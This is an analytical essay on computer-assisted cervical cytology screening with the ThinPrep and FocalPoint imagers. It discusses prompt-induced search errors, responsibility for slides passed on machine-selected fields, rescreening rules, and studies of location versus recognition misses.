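Drew and colleagues reported in 2012 that computer prompts can make people worse at finding what the software has not marked. This has since become a common explanation for the disappointing results of prompts in mammography. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark attracts attention, so the person searches that area first and the others less, and may miss the cancer if the mark is in the wrong place. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses a related mechanism, in which a false mark leads the person to stop searching too early, but treats it as unproven for this kind of prompt.

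This effect can hardly occur in location-guided screening. The experiments measure how much a prompt reduces the search of unprompted areas, but here the workflow, rather than the reader's psychology, already eliminates that search unless the reader triggers full review. This also limits the remedies. According to the title of the study on fallibility, people find more cancers when the software's fallibility is made plain to them. A mammogram reader who gets that warning can look harder at the unmarked tissue, but a cytotechnologist can only send more slides to full review. The second reader's results in the timing study give an idea of the extra time this takes.

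Over-reliance on prompts could still matter during full review, when the reader sees the unprompted areas for the first time. By then the reader has marked at least one suspicious cell and may expect the diagnosis to rest on it. If that cell is low-grade and a few high-grade cells lie elsewhere, a hurried review could leave the slide undergraded. This is conjecture, and undergraded slides were also common in manual reading.

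Something similar may happen within a single field. In Manchester and in Halford's study, some of the missed cells lay at the edge of the view. This may be only because the imager's fields don't overlap, but if readers also expect the suspicious object to be near the centre, they may search the edge less carefully, as with unprompted areas of the slide.

Prompts may also influence the judgement that follows the search. In the first experiment of the fallibility study, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory found this in only some of its experiments. Cytotechnologists see wrong prompts all day, since nearly every field selected on a normal slide is one, so they may learn to discount what the machine selects. The FocalPoint GS also gives a prompt about the whole slide by displaying its rank and quintile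 on the monitor. *The message matters* reports that changing the software's recommendation affects how well people detect cancer. Cytotechnologists may therefore be more likely to dismiss a doubtful cell on a slide ranked among the least suspicious than the same cell on a slide ranked among the most suspicious. MAVARIC did not test this, but a laboratory could do so by hiding the rank from half of its readers.

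The order of searching and prompting also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared two ways of reading mammograms. In one, the software's marks appeared with the image. In the other, people searched the image unaided, then saw the marks and could change their answer. People who searched unaided first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start.

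The exception is the more relevant result for guided cervical screening, because a reader can recognise only what the machine has located. Showing the prompt first seems to be better for those cases, though people still missed 6% of the cancers that were marked. Guided screening cannot gain the general advantage of searching first, because a full manual reading would remove the saving in time. The experiment also bears on an objection to MAVARIC, that guided readers may have been careless because they knew a colleague would read the slide after them. People in the experiment searched better when they knew marks were coming, although critics of the search-first arrangement had argued that they would search carelessly. That weakens the objection slightly, but waiting for a machine's marks is different from relying on a colleague.

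### Context and search skill

A cytotechnologist who reads a whole slide learns what is typical of it. If most of the nuclei are slightly enlarged, as they can be on an inflamed slide, one more enlarged nucleus is less suspicious. The evidence that guided readers do worse without this context is the opinion of the Manchester panel.

Readers who are in doubt can open the whole slide to see the context, so losing it should do harm mainly when they feel no doubt. The imager could make doubt less likely. Its 22 fields cover about 18% of the cell spot and over-represent dark nuclei, because the algorithm ranks fields partly by nuclear darkness. A dark nucleus that would stand out among ordinary cells may look unremarkable after 15 fields of other dark nuclei. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to show readers the same abnormal field once among selected fields and once among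 random ones. For the second reader in the timing study, however, context made little practical difference, because seeing the whole slide changed the verdict on only about one in seven of the opened negatives.

One worry is that people who rarely search whole slides will get worse at it. In the timing study's sequential mode, the first reader examined about 14 whole slides a day, the second about 35 and the third about 20. Almost all of these examinations came after the reader had seen something suspicious. Each reader had about two slides a day that needed a search from scratch because there were no selected fields to start from. The second reader's low threshold, which produced so many false alarms, also gave that reader far more practice.

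It is unknown whether two slides a day is enough to keep the skill. MAVARIC can't show this, because the laboratory read every slide by hand throughout the trial. Kitchener and colleagues found no trend over the three years in how often the two methods disagreed. The before-and-after studies measured what laboratories reported with the imager, not how well their staff could still screen without it. A fair test would give whole slides to people who have used an imager for years and to people who have not, and compare their misses.

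If the skill does fade, cytotechnologists would read some of the hardest slides less well, because slides the machine can't process go to the same people who spend most of the day on selected fields. In the Brazilian FocalPoint study, two of the three cancers were on such slides.

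## Who has read a slide that was passed on its selected fields

A woman whose slide passes on its selected fields gets the same negative report as a woman whose slide a cytotechnologist has read in full. In the first case, device labels, laboratory rules and billing codes differ on whether a person screened the slide with a machine's help or a machine screened it and a person rechecked part of it. The wording matters for deciding how much of a slide a second reader should check and who is responsible for a missed lesion.

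### Labels, laws and billing codes

Cytyc's original label for the ThinPrep Imaging System describes the imager's role in two ways. In the statement of intended use, it is a device "to assist in primary cervical cancer screening", which leaves the screening to the cytotechnologist. Under limitations, slides that undergo "primary automated screening" require "manual rescreening of the selected fields of view", which implies that the machine has already screened them.

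"Primary" probably distinguished later machines from the earliest ones, which rechecked smears that a person had already read. A primary screening device was one that read the smear first. "Rescreening" is harder to defend, because the cytotechnologist has no earlier result to check. According to Cytyc, the scanner outputs only locations, and always 22 of them, whether the slide is normal or full of cancer cells.

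Hologic's *ThinPrep Integrated Imager Instructions for Use* (2021) keeps both phrases but now calls the device "semi-automated" and allows either a cytotechnologist or a pathologist to do the rescreening. It also says that after the scan the device "acts as an automated microscope".

The federal rule for cytology laboratories, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires laboratories that use "automated and semi-automated screening devices" to follow the manufacturer's instructions. In effect this gives the device's label legal force, including the instruction that the cytotechnologist completes the diagnosis if the selected fields show nothing abnormal. The rule does not settle who has read a slide passed in this way.

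American billing codes classify the machine's work as screening. Laboratories bill the test under code 88175, which covers "screening by automated system and manual rescreening or review, under physician supervision". Code 88174 covers the same automated screening without the manual step, so it fits the slides that FocalPoint clears without anyone reading them. The supervising physician doesn't normally see a slide that passed.

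Cytyc's limit of 200 guided slides a day is twice the manual limit, so it counts a slide passed on its selected fields as half a slide, although the cytotechnologist has seen about 18% of it. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, laboratories were unsure whether to count a slide that also went to full review as one slide or one and a half, until an official e-bulletin set the count at one and a half. Dr Henry, a specialist interviewed in the article, said that nobody yet knew how the new equipment's workloads affected accuracy.

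New York State Department of Health (2016) requires laboratories to name the semi-automated method in the report of a Pap test, so a doctor who reads the report knows that a machine was used. But the method has the same name whether the cytotechnologist stopped after 22 fields or went on to read the whole slide, so the doctor doesn't know how much of the slide anyone looked at.

### Who could have caught the miss?

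Cytyc's statement of intended use and Hologic's term "automated microscope" both support the view that the machine selects fields and a person interprets them. Publicity for the Integrated Imager gave the computer a larger role. HCPLive's report on Hologic's announcement of the approval described a "dual review process" that "combines human interpretative expertise with computer imaging power". Khalbuss and colleagues instead call interactive systems the "cytotechnologist's cytotechnologist", in which the person and the computer "depend upon each other for Pap test interpretation".

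These accounts all seem reasonable while the system is working. One way to test them is to consider a woman who had disease but whose slide was passed, and ask who could have prevented the miss.

| What went wrong | Could the cytotechnologist have caught it? | Could the imager have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scrape collected no abnormal cells | No | No |
| The abnormal cells lay only outside the selected fields | Only if a harmless cell had triggered full review | Yes, by ranking them higher |
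| The abnormal cells were in the fields and the reader passed them | Yes | No, it had already shown them |

The view that the machine selects the fields and the human reads them fits the bottom row, where the cells were under the lens and only the cytotechnologist could have called them abnormal. It fails for the middle row, because a person can't have read fields that never came into view. A defender could reply that the cytotechnologist reads 22 fields and the laboratory reports on the slide. But to get from "these 22 fields are normal" to "this slide is normal", the laboratory has to rely on the ranking and assume that if the 22 most suspicious fields are harmless, the other 98 are too. The cytotechnologist can't check that assumption on the slide at hand. The FDA accepted it in general when it approved the device.

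"Dual review" is the weakest of the three because it suggests two reviewers going over the same slide in parallel, either of whom can raise the alarm. The system works in series. The machine selects 22 fields without judging whether their cells are abnormal, and a person then reviews those fields but not the other 98. No part of a passed ThinPrep slide therefore gets a verdict from two reviewers.

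Khalbuss and colleagues come closest to an answer, since the lesion is missed if either the machine or the cytotechnologist fails. Their dependence is unequal, though, because cytotechnologists can correct the machine's false alarms but not its omissions.

Their nickname also points to a precedent. Cytotechnologists have always searched slides for the pathologist, marked the suspicious places and referred them, roughly as the imager now does for the cytotechnologist. Pathologists don't normally see the slides that cytotechnologists pass as negative, and this is accepted practice. So a medical report that relies on someone else's search is not new. But laboratories must check each cytotechnologist's negatives and reassess the person's workload, as described below, whereas no comparable routine check exists for the imager's ranking after approval.

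Elsewhere in their paper, Khalbuss and colleagues warn that when a pathologist consults a distant colleague by sending still pictures of a slide, the colleague "sees what the sender wants them to see". They add that this partial view may matter in difficult cases. They don't apply the warning to imagers, but the situation is similar, except that an imager has no intentions and the cytotechnologist can always open the rest of the slide.

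### Reading the negatives again

The federal rule requires laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cases they call negative before reporting them. The sample must include cases from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and the first screener should not know which slides will be chosen. According to PathologyOutlines, the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, similarly requires rescreening of at least 10% of each cytotechnologist's negative cases.

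Neither requirement specifies whether a slide that passed on 22 fields must be read in full the second time. The natural interpretation is that it must, and published checks on imaged slides have involved reading the whole slide. But Hologic uses "rescreening" for a look at the selected fields, so a laboratory where a second person looked at only the same 22 fields could claim, in the label's terms, to have rescreened the slide. It is unclear how many laboratories do this.

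The two kinds of rescreening detect different errors. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 abnormal slides produced 50 location misses and 95 recognition misses. Suppose a second reader recognises 90% of the abnormal slides whose fields contain abnormal cells, a person reading whole slides catches 80%, and errors are independent. The last row of the table, for BD's directed quality control, assumes that half of the recognition misses and a fifth of the location misses are in the highest-scoring 15% of negatives.

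| Check on the negative slides | Location misses found (of 50) | Recognition misses found (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10%, selected fields again | 0 | 9 |
| Random 10%, whole slide | 4 | 8 |
| Highest-scoring 15%, whole slide | 8 | 38 |

Random rescreening finds few misses of either kind because it skips 90% of negative slides. Reviewing the same fields again is slightly better at finding recognition misses but cannot find location misses.

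These figures are probably too high. Khalbuss and colleagues report that knowing the original diagnosis affects the sensitivity of a review, and a rescreener always knows that the slide was called negative. People also have trouble finding abnormal cells when a slide has few of them. The review *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* describes a study in which 34 of 43 missed smears had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 smears that the laboratory had correctly called abnormal.

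Rescreening is also a poor way to monitor the imager. A laboratory that reads 50,000 slides a year, 0.7% of them with HSIL, has 350 HSIL slides. If the imager fails to locate the HSIL on 2% of these, roughly the rate estimated from Manchester, it misses seven slides a year. A random tenth of the negatives would contain an average of 0.7 of them, and whole-slide readers would find one about every two years. The imager could miss twice as many HSIL slides and the laboratory would be unlikely to notice.

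Laboratories instead use the results to judge people. PathologyOutlines calls the error rate from 10% rescreening an effective tool for monitoring quality continuously, and describes its use for individual cytotechnologists. In the table's middle row, four of the 12 misses the laboratory finds are location misses. Unless someone checks where the missed cells lay, a third of the errors on the cytotechnologist's record would be for cells the machine never showed.

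Other safeguards also focus on the screener. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), in a document on proposed revisions, includes a requirement to assess people who use a semi-automated device at least every three months in their first year, instead of every six months. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening* (Elsheikh, 2012) reports that a professional task force wanted at least 15% of slides to get full manual review. That would expose more of the unselected fields, but how many location misses it would catch depends on which slides make up the 15%.

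### When the machine chooses the slides to recheck

BD's directed quality control is closer to a true dual review than anything in the ThinPrep system, because the slide score amounts to a second assessment of the whole slide. Khalbuss and colleagues write that rescreening slides chosen this way finds more false negatives than the random rescreening that federal rules require. In the table, it finds 46 misses, compared with 12 for random rescreening.

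Nearly all of the directed sample's advantage over a random one is in finding recognition misses. It is weak at finding location misses because the slide score comes from the same field scores that left the abnormal cells out of the top ten fields. Such a slide can score high only if something else on it looked suspicious. A random 15% sample, read in full, would find six of the 50 location misses, and the directed sample would find eight on these assumptions. If only a tenth of the location misses scored in the top 15%, the directed sample would find four, fewer than the random one.

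A laboratory could fix this by reserving part of its rescreening for a small random sample of negatives, including low-scoring ones. This would turn up very few lesions, but it could reveal a software fault that might go unnoticed for years under directed rescreening.

### Rescreening every slide that passed

Martin, Michael and colleagues (2014), in *Does total manual rescreening of negative pap tests … add any value?*, describe 3,340 slides that cytotechnologists at one laboratory had passed as negative on the basis of 22 machine-selected fields. The cytotechnologist who had passed each slide then read it in full. Using the laboratory's criteria for review, the cytotechnologists sent 674 slides (20%) to a pathologist, and 181 (5.4% of the total) were finally diagnosed as abnormal.

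| New diagnosis | Slides |
|---|---|
| ASC-US | 147 |
| LSIL | 19 |
| Atypical glandular cells | 9 |
| ASC-H | 6 |
| HSIL | 0 |

Biopsies found only one CIN2. Martin and colleagues conclude that the imager is highly accurate in excluding HSIL and that laboratories don't need to rescreen everything.

The 5.4% reported as the false-negative rate is the share of passed slides that turned out to be abnormal. The usual false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides that pass, would be much higher here. If the laboratory called 8% of all its slides abnormal at the first reading, then 10,000 slides would include 800 detected abnormal slides and about 500 missed ones, a false-negative rate of 38%. Most of those 500 would be ASC-US, so the 38% reflects the instability of that category more than danger to the women.

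HPV results support that reading. Of the 147 women with an HPV result, 43 (29%) were positive. In Rochester, close to half of ordinary ASC-US reports were HPV-positive, and in Manchester about 15% of women with normal smears would be expected to carry the virus. If those rates held in Martin's laboratory, about two in five of the new diagnoses would be ASC-US of the usual kind, and the rest would be normal slides that seemed suspicious on a second look. This estimate is rough because HPV rates vary with age and place.

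The absence of HSIL is more important. Finding none in 3,340 slides gives an upper limit of about nine per 10,000. The Pittsburgh laboratory also found none when its staff reread 3,400 passed slides by hand, and combining the two results lowers the limit to between four and five per 10,000. At a prevalence of 70 HSIL slides per 10,000, the imager and its readers could still be missing about 6% of them. The limit assumes that the rereaders would have recognised any HSIL, and in Martin's study they were looking for errors in their own work.

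Martin and colleagues did not separate abnormal cells missed because they lay outside the selected fields from those missed because the cytotechnologist misjudged them. A full rescreening covers the 22 fields again, so some of the 181 new diagnoses may come from cells that the cytotechnologist saw the first time but judged differently the second. The result therefore measures what a complete second reading adds.

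### Going back to earlier slides

When a woman has HSIL or cancer, an American laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. New York State Department of Health (2016) extends this to slides that the laboratory called unsatisfactory. This check is far more efficient than random rescreening because it concentrates on women known to have disease. But it happens only after at least one missed chance of treatment, and only if the same laboratory later detects the woman's lesion. It therefore misses women whose lesions cleared up or who moved away.

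Barroeta, Reilly and colleagues (2012), in *Utility of the Thin Prep Imaging System in the detection of squamous intraepithelial abnormalities*, applied this kind of review to imaged slides. Their laboratory read 111,080 Pap tests in 2007 and reported HSIL on 180. In 45 of these cases, the woman had had a negative imager-screened test within the previous year. Two screeners who did not know the results reviewed the original 22 fields of each earlier slide, and every slide was then read in full.

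| Result of the review | Slides |
|---|---|
| Still negative | 31 |
| Abnormal cells in the original 22 fields | 9 |
| Abnormal cells only outside them | 4 |

The categories add up to 44, one fewer than the number of cases. About 70% of the slides held no abnormal cells that anyone could find, so in most of these women the scrape had probably missed the lesion, or the lesion had developed since. Of the 13 slides that showed an abnormality, four were location misses (31%, interval 9% to 61%).

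From the same review, Barroeta and colleagues calculate that the imager had a sensitivity of 99.95% for any abnormality and 99.07% for HSIL. The 99.95% is misleading. Four misses at a miss rate of 0.05% imply a denominator of about 8,000 slides, presumably all the abnormal slides that the laboratory reported in a year. But a missed slide could be counted only if the woman was diagnosed with HSIL soon afterwards, so the calculation leaves out every other abnormal slide that passed.

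Goyal, Heymann and colleagues (2021) studied a narrower group of 57 women who had a negative Pap test and a positive HPV test between July 2013 and June 2018, and HSIL on tissue within six months. Four reviewers independently read these women's slides and 57 slides from HPV-negative women whose follow-up was negative. They then reviewed the HSIL group together, using the imager. Seventeen slides were still negative or were unsatisfactory. Four others had rare abnormal cells outside the selected fields. The remaining 36 negative results were errors of screening or interpretation.

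Goyal and colleagues also describe the patterns that readers had passed, mainly atypical metaplastic cells (from the zone where one type of lining is changing into another), atypical repair (cells from healing tissue) and rare syncytial groups, in which the borders between cells are indistinct. Normal metaplasia and normal repair are common and harmless, and a reader who has learnt to dismiss them will dismiss the dangerous versions too, however alert he or she is. Training on these patterns seems more likely to help than changing the algorithm.

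### How much hindsight adds

Barroeta's and Goyal's teams took precautions against hindsight bias, but a Polish audit of ordinary cervical screening indicates how large that bias can be. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports preceding the diagnoses of invasive cervical cancer*, three experts reread 374 negative slides from women who later had cancer, mixed with 830 slides that the programme had reported as normal to hide which were which. At least two of the three experts judged 204 of the 374 slides abnormal (54.6%), and also 198 of the 830 (23.9%).

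If the experts would call 23.9% of truly normal slides abnormal, then only about 40% of the cancer group's slides were real misses, not 55%. This correction may be too large, since some of the 830 may really have been abnormal. But the experts called slides high-grade far more often in the cancer group (42.5% against 12.3%), so the reviews found a real difference between the groups.

The background rate depends heavily on the review method. In Martin's routine rescreening, only 5.4% of passed slides were reclassified as abnormal. At that rate, a second reader would have called two or three of Barroeta's 44 slides abnormal even if none of the women had gone on to have HSIL. At the Polish rate it would have been ten or eleven, which is most of the 13. The lower rate is probably the better guide, because Barroeta's screeners were blinded and a full reading confirmed all nine slides with abnormal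 cells in the fields, but the higher rate can't be dismissed.

### Where the missed cells were

Five studies have re-examined missed slides and recorded whether the selected fields contained the abnormal cells. The Manchester row excludes the six slides that FocalPoint cleared without showing anyone its fields.

| Study | Missed slides reviewed | In the selected fields | Outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
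| Manchester trial | CIN2+ that guided reading missed | 46 | 9 |
| Halford and colleagues | Misses in a split-sample study | 31 | 6 |
| Friedlander and colleagues | Glandular cancers first reported as benign | 8 | 1 |
| Barroeta and colleagues | Negative slides before HSIL | 9 | 4 |
| Goyal and colleagues | HPV-positive negatives before HSIL | 36 | 4 |
| Total | | 130 | 24 |

Overall, 16% of the misses were location misses. This figure is only a rough summary, because the studies used different slides and rules, and two included other imagers or glandular disease. Still, the share was between 10% and 16% in every study except Barroeta's, which had only 13 misses.

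So when a known lesion is missed, the cytotechnologist has usually had the cells in view. This supports the manufacturer's modest description of the imager as a pointer, at least as far as blame is concerned, but less strongly than it appears to. A reviewer can find a recognition miss by looking at 22 fields, but has to search the whole slide for a location miss, often for a handful of cells. If the reviewers overlooked two in every five location misses, the true number of location misses would be 40 out of 170, or 24%. The arrangement may also have contributed to some of the recognition misses, for the reasons the Manchester panel gave.

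### Using the stored coordinates

The reviews were possible because the imager keeps the coordinates of the fields it selects. Cytyc's system also stores the coordinates of anything the cytotechnologist marked, along with the slide's completion status. A laboratory that finds HSIL in a woman with an earlier negative slide therefore has most of the information it needs to work out what went wrong.

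A reviewer first checks the slide for marks. If the cytotechnologist marked a field, a person then searched the entire slide and still passed it, which is an ordinary manual miss that had little to do with the choice of fields. If there are no marks, the slide was passed on its 22 fields, and the reviewer can return to them. Abnormal cells in those fields mean a recognition miss. If the fields look normal, someone has to read the rest of the slide, and abnormal cells elsewhere mean a location miss. If the slide has no abnormal cells, the scrape probably failed to collect them.

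To limit hindsight bias, the laboratory should mix the slide with negative slides from women who stayed well. According to *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, European guidelines already recommend something similar for audits of cancers, which is to mix the false-negative slides with randomly selected ones and rescreen them all. The slides from healthy women would also give each laboratory its own background rate, which would be more useful than one from Poland.

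There is little evidence that laboratories do this outside research. The federal rule on earlier slides mainly deals with the patient. If the review finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, the laboratory must tell her doctor and amend the report. It can do both without knowing whether the missed cells were in the selected fields, and the rule does not require the coordinates.

Because the imager can't scan a ThinPrep slide twice, a laboratory that has lost the original list can't recreate it. A slide already signed out on the machine may also be hard to reopen, as the Manchester reviewers found.

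The larger problem is that a single laboratory finds too few missed slides. Barroeta's laboratory read more than 111,000 tests in a year and found 13 missed slides to classify, of which four were location misses. At that rate, a laboratory would need several years to tell a fault in the algorithm from bad luck. Pooling results from many laboratories would solve this and show which kinds of cell the ranking tends to leave out. Hologic and BD have customers all over the country using the same software, so they are better placed than any single laboratory to collect these results.
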